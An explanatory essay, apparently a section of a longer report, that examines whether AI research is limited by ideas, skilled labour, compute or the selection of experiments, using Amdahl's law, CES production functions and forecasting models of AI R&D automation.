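We can test the argument from old ideas by imagining that the original inventors had as many capable programmers as they wanted, but only the chips and data of their day.

| Case | Further ideas it needed | Data and compute at the time | Would programmers alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 1991 | Idle experts, balanced use | Far too little | No |
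| Diffusion, 2015 | Simpler objective, better network | Enough for small images | Possibly, by trial and error |
| Reinforcement learning, 1992 | Transformers, written reasoning | Far too little | No |

A shortage of labour plausibly held back only one of the three cases, and even there the programmers would have needed new ideas. The slogan is more accurate if "execution" includes compute, since two of the ideas had to wait for bigger computers. This fits Ilya Sutskever's remark that people in the 1990s had good ideas and small machines. But all three cases also needed further ideas, so we can't infer much about whether ideas were scarce from how early the original ones appeared.

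The argument also considers only ideas that succeeded. Suppose that 100 promising ideas existed in 2015 and two of them turned out to matter. Someone who looks back from those two successes will find an old idea behind each, and may conclude that the good ideas were there all along. But a lab choosing in 2015 would have had to pick from all 100 without knowing which two would matter. The Universal Transformer looked at least as promising in 2018 as many changes that succeeded, but it never caught on, so someone looking back from the successes would miss it.

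Hindsight can also make ideas look worse than they are. Some failed ideas would probably work now with more compute or one missing trick, as diffusion did after 2018, but a history of successes leaves them out too.

Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, a statistician at York University in Toronto, argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) that the field wastes many ideas in this way, because reviewers reward high benchmark scores and elaborate theorems and reject simple ideas that have neither. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes an approach called "Ideas First", in which researchers state an idea, predict a visible pattern it should cause in real models (its "signature"), and design a small experiment to look for that pattern. For example, if training on blends of two images teaches a network to treat the space between them smoothly, its outputs should change steadily as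 one image fades into the other.

An "idea" here means a claim about how or why a system behaves, and it need not improve anything. Small experiments are easier to defend for such claims than for a new optimiser, which is meant to be faster at full size. Critics reply that researchers can tune a custom-made experiment, even unconsciously, until it confirms what they hoped. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges this but argues that clearly stated predictions can be just as rigorous as benchmarks if researchers also run control experiments in which the pattern should not appear.

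The position paper doesn't count the neglected ideas or show that any of them would have mattered. Its own examples of benchmark-driven work include AlexNet, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the efficiency gains to two changes, one of which is Chinchilla. Its complaint about unequal resources is more convincing. If small groups have sharp ideas that they never test because reviewers expect large experiments, then those groups are short of compute and engineers, and execution is their bottleneck.

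## What automation would have to supply, according to models of research

Economists and forecasters have built models to estimate how much faster a lab's research would go if AI supplied what the lab lacked. Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, but the models show which guesses matter most.

### When only the coding gets faster

The simplest model is Amdahl's law. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued that speeding up one part of a computer's work gains little if the rest stays slow. In its usual form, the law is:

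S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, *s* is how many times as fast that part becomes, and *S* is how many times as fast the whole job becomes.

If a project's time is 30 per cent thinking, 40 per cent coding and debugging, and 30 per cent waiting for runs, making coding ten times as fast cuts the total to 64 per cent of the original, so the project goes 1.56 times as fast. Instant coding would raise that only to 1.67. Even an AI that did all the coding and thinking instantly would still have to wait for the runs, so the project would go only 3.3 times as fast.

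In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa applies the same law to all the labour in AI research. Kwa guesses that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks. If AI does those tasks in almost no time, researchers' labour goes 1.33 to 2 times as far. It would go 50 times as far at 98 per cent automation and 100 times as far at 99 per cent, so the last few tasks that need a person matter a lot.

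Amdahl's law assumes that researchers stick to their original plan, but faster coding changes which experiments are worth running. An idea with a 5 per cent chance of success may well be worth testing if the coding takes an afternoon rather than two weeks. Researchers then run more experiments, and the law leaves out the improvements they find through the extra ones.

It is also easy to overestimate how much AI contributes. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken by hand, but treated the time saved as an upper limit because the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI.

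Anthropic's code figures suggest that the mix of work has changed a lot. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers would have twice as much time for everything else. But Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code as before. Either code can partly replace other work, or much of the extra code contributes little.

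In a July 2026 note for METR, with which some colleagues disagree, Kwa calculated what the eightfold rise in code would mean for research output if the extra code were as good as the old. If output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only code has increased, researchers produce 2.8 times as much (the square root of 8). This estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved away from coding, so AI must have sped coding up about 23-fold to produce that much code, which also freed a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they must have moved towards coding, and a speed-up of about fivefold is enough.

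Research depends on compute as well as labour, so a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up the lab by less than that. Kwa estimated a 1.8-fold overall speed-up, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. That is close to the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic, but both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

### How far labour can replace compute

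Amdahl's law also treats the time spent waiting for runs as fixed. A lab can shorten the wait by buying chips, or by thinking harder and running fewer experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into output. In this debate they mostly use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

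*Y* is research output, *L* is labour and *C* is research compute, each as a multiple of today's level. The weight *a* is between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent more labour than today raises output by about *a* per cent. σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on output no matter how much labour the lab adds. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes and output has no ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

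The table gives research output for equal weights and unchanged compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The results in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 2.4 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 15 with a hundred times. The elasticity therefore matters much more for forecasts of what huge numbers of AI researchers could do than for forecasts of the next few years. Forethought's interviewees expected a 2- to 20-fold increase from 900 times the labour, which corresponds to elasticities of about 0.5 to 0.93.

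The weight *a* determines what the bottleneck is today, and estimates of it also differ. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so doubling labour speeds up research by 46 per cent and doubling compute speeds it up by 37 per cent. In Kwa's February model, the gains are 7 to 27 per cent for labour and 43 to 84 per cent for compute. The estimates differ partly because Greenblatt's formula covers researchers working faster, while Kwa's covers more researchers working in parallel, who partly duplicate one another's efforts. Agents can supply both kinds of labour, but a lab that only runs more copies should expect the smaller gain.

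### Two answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what labs buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The two are substitutes if labs responded by increasing compute per researcher by a larger factor than the relative price fell, and complements if they increased it by a smaller factor. They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

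With compute measured as raw calculations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured by the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

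A simplified example shows how the same purchases can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and a lab uses 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in calculations, the elasticity is log 100 divided by log 10, or 2. If the lab's largest training run has also grown 100-fold, each researcher can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. Measured in frontier-sized experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the number per researcher stayed the same when the price changed.

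The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments each lab could run is therefore constant by assumption, and experiments per researcher vary only because headcount does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments, whereas Whitfill and Wu's ratio implies 25 per cent. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio was the same over time and across labs, but nobody knows whether it was.

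The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, which changes the two inputs from substitutes to weak complements. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.89, ten times the labour would still allow research to go about 2.9 times as fast.

Their method also assumes that labs can freely buy the cheapest mix of staff and chips, which isn't true if skilled researchers are hard to find.

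Whether to count raw compute or frontier experiments depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. The 2021 retest of transformer variants found three lasting ideas with a small model, which favours counting raw compute. The Chinchilla rule favours counting frontier experiments, because small runs would barely have revealed its value. Labs probably face a mixture, with a low elasticity for ideas that matter only at scale and a higher one for other ideas.

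### Reasons to expect compute to matter less

Before these estimates appeared, Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's interviewers, argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that compute would hold AI research back less than economic data suggest. He was replying to critics who applied elasticities from other industries to AI research. One such estimate, 0.7 for American manufacturing, implies that unlimited labour would make research only about six times as fast.

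Davidson thought that figure implausibly low. Studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a firm has more workers, not when its workers become far cleverer or think a hundred times as fast. Factories also have no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model, or of stopping an experiment early when it is clearly failing. And when a lab makes its algorithms twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Davidson preferred an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a severe limit only after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

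This argument has the same weakness as the estimate from raw compute. More efficient algorithms don't give a lab more frontier-sized experiments if it uses the savings to train bigger models. Davidson replied that the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous decade without slowing progress. A commenter pointed out that each lab may still have run plenty of them, and Davidson admitted being unsure about the trend.

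Greenblatt objected that the formula is symmetrical, so if a shortage of compute limits what labour can achieve, a shortage of labour must also limit what compute can achieve. Compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in the 13 years since AlexNet, while labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the elasticity were low, an extra unit of one of the two should be almost worthless by now, yet labs spend heavily on both. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against low elasticities for raw compute. It is weaker against the version based on frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

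None of these arguments implies that faster coding is enough. Most of the savings Davidson describes come from designing experiments better, which requires AI that understands what a small or unfinished run can show. Forethought's interviewees also suggested moving to research that rarely needs large experiments, such as improving the software around a finished model.

### Better choices from the same chips

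The production function above treats all labour as the same. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates coding from research taste, which here includes skill at learning from experiments. The model's calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how much of the coding AI can do, starting from METR's time horizons, and add the AI's coding labour to people's.
2. Combine coding labour with compute in a CES function to get experiment throughput.
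3. Multiply throughput by research taste, the average value a team gets from each experiment. The product is called research effort.
4. Convert research effort into more efficient software, allowing for improvements that get harder to find.

Because taste multiplies throughput, better selection raises output even when the number of experiments can't grow. The main default settings are as follows.

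| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on coding labour | 0.5 | 100 times the coders count as 10 times |
| Exponent on compute | 0.65 | 10 times the compute counts as 4.5 times |
| Elasticity between the two | 0.87 | They are slight complements |
| Taste of a researcher in the top 0.1 per cent | 3.7 | Each experiment yields 3.7 times what a median researcher gets |

With these settings and equal weights, 100 times as many coders would multiply throughput by about 2.9. Giving a team of median researchers the taste of the top 0.1 per cent would multiply output by 3.7 with no extra coders or chips. In the earlier example of forty ideas, that gain would lift the random team's hit rate from 5 to 18.5 per cent, about what it would achieve by correctly picking the best of every four ideas.

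The AI Futures Project says that only some of its settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The throughput settings come largely from people's estimates of what would happen with, for example, ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. The 90 per cent range for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times, which covers nearly every position in the debate about compute. The evidence on how taste varies between researchers includes a survey with 12 responses.

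Kwa criticised the model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in Kwa's own February alternative for METR. Changing one of the 33, which describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative leaves out research taste because, Kwa argues, early research taste is continuous with the planning that coding already involves. This omission makes the alternative simpler, but it can't represent a lab whose agents write excellent code for badly chosen experiments.

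The model also averages taste across researchers, which is questionable because a few leaders decide what hundreds of others work on. An AI that improved only those leaders' decisions could matter far more than the average implies. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that taste comes from experience of experiments and loses value as a field moves on. If so, AI couldn't acquire it once from old papers and would need a steady supply of new results, which takes compute.

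Taste is hard to measure. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 77 per cent that the group estimated for an experienced researcher. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, and in the Stanford studies experts' scores for proposals barely predicted how the projects turned out. A model could therefore score poorly on TASTE and still choose better experiments than the researchers who set the answers.

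### The tasks left to people

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models a research team with a fixed budget and many tasks that complement one another. In his model, how much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how cost-effective it is at them compared with people, and how severely a weak task holds back the rest.

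If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The table assumes some substitution, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and gives the rate of progress relative to that of a human team on the same budget.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 10 times as cost-effective as people | AI unlimitedly cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 4 |
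| 90% | 6.8 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 10,000 |

When AI does 50 per cent of research tasks, even an infinitely capable AI raises progress only fourfold, because people still do the other half. Once AI does 90 per cent, making it more productive at those tasks matters a great deal. An AI company that wants faster research should therefore widen the range of tasks its agents can do before making them much better at the ones they already do.

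In Jones's model, a 1 per cent gain in AI's productivity raises the rate of progress by 1 per cent multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on machines. In the 50 per cent row, with AI ten times as cost-effective, that share is 24 per cent, so progress speeds up by 0.24 per cent. The share falls as AI improves at a fixed set of tasks, because the team moves money towards the tasks that only people can do.

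*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in efficiency and capability as parts of a feedback loop. As technology advances, greater efficiency lets each unit of compute do more research work, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If only efficiency improved, those tasks would eventually limit progress.

Neither model includes a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Jones counts all research equipment as machines and lets the team buy more at the going price, while the 2026 model explicitly leaves out experimental compute. A frontier lab could automate every human task and still have to wait for chips. If the last human task is choosing which experiments to run, both that task and the chip supply limit progress, and a small improvement in choosing experiments could be worth more than a large one in coding.

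### Ideas that take more work to find

If good ideas run out, the same research effort brings less progress. The best-known evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

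The most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper also found declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

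"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and colleagues measures progress per researcher, not the number of proposals, so despite its title it does not refute the claim that ideas are abundant. Suppose a lab has 300 candidate ideas, tests 100 of them a year, and finds 10 that each improve efficiency by 1 per cent. Ten years later it has 3,000 candidates, tests 200 a year with twice the staff, and again finds 10 improvements of 1 per cent. Its research productivity has halved even though it has ten times as many candidate ideas.

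Productivity would fall in the same way if good ideas remained just as common but each test took more work. That is plausible in machine learning, where models keep getting bigger. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A 40 per cent improvement adds far more transistors to a modern chip than it did to a chip in 1971, and it isn't obvious that the two improvements should take the same effort.

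Machine learning appears to show the same pattern, but much faster. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year, although one recent estimate is a tenth. Frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If research effort triples every year while efficiency improves at a constant rate, research productivity as Bloom defines it falls by two-thirds a year. The actual decline is smaller because the staff numbers include people who don't do research and rival labs repeat one another's secret experiments. Still, rapid progress seems to have depended on rapidly growing inputs.

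AI must therefore more than offset falling returns if research is to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Both numbers are rough. Below the threshold, AI can still make research considerably faster, but it can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

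Agents may also use up the easy improvements first. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR in which an agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height and leaves the rest. By March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running the same agent again does not produce another week's worth, because it has already found the improvements it is capable of finding. A lab with such agents would see a burst of progress each time a better AI model arrived, and then a slowdown.

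### How to tell which input is scarce

Labs could collect much of the evidence they need. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that labs track how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided between uses, and what share of research spending goes on machines. These records can't identify the bottleneck by themselves, but a lab could look for it by giving some randomly chosen teams more chips and others more agents, then comparing the number of trustworthy results. Whitfill and Wu hope to estimate the elasticity from randomised trials.

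A lab would also have to test some ideas it had rejected to tell whether it lacks good ideas or selects poorly. If a random sample of rejects does about as well as the ideas the lab chose, its selection adds nothing. If almost all the rejects fail and the chosen ideas rarely succeed either, better selection would help little. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if one reject in twenty is good, a sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no good ideas.

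The table sets out the four cases. The sizes come from the examples and models above, so they are rough estimates of what each kind of help could achieve. A lab may be in more than one case at once.

| Scarce input | What AI must supply | Likely size of the gain | Observation that would identify the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Reliable coding, debugging and monitoring | Up to 1.7 times from coding alone; about 2 to 4 times from ten times all labour | Chips stand idle, and extra agents produce more trustworthy results without extra chips |
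| Research compute | More information from each chip, through smaller tests, early stopping and faster code | About 1.4 to 1.8 times for each doubling of efficiency | Extra chips produce more results, while extra agents only lengthen the queue |
| Selection | Better predictions than the staff's of which ideas will work at full scale | Up to about 4 times for a team that chooses badly; little for one that chooses well | Rejected ideas do about as well as chosen ones when the lab tests both |
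| Good ideas | New kinds of idea, not more variants of old ones | Little from faster execution; from a few per cent to many times for a single new idea | Gains level off despite more reliable tests, and rejected ideas nearly all fail |
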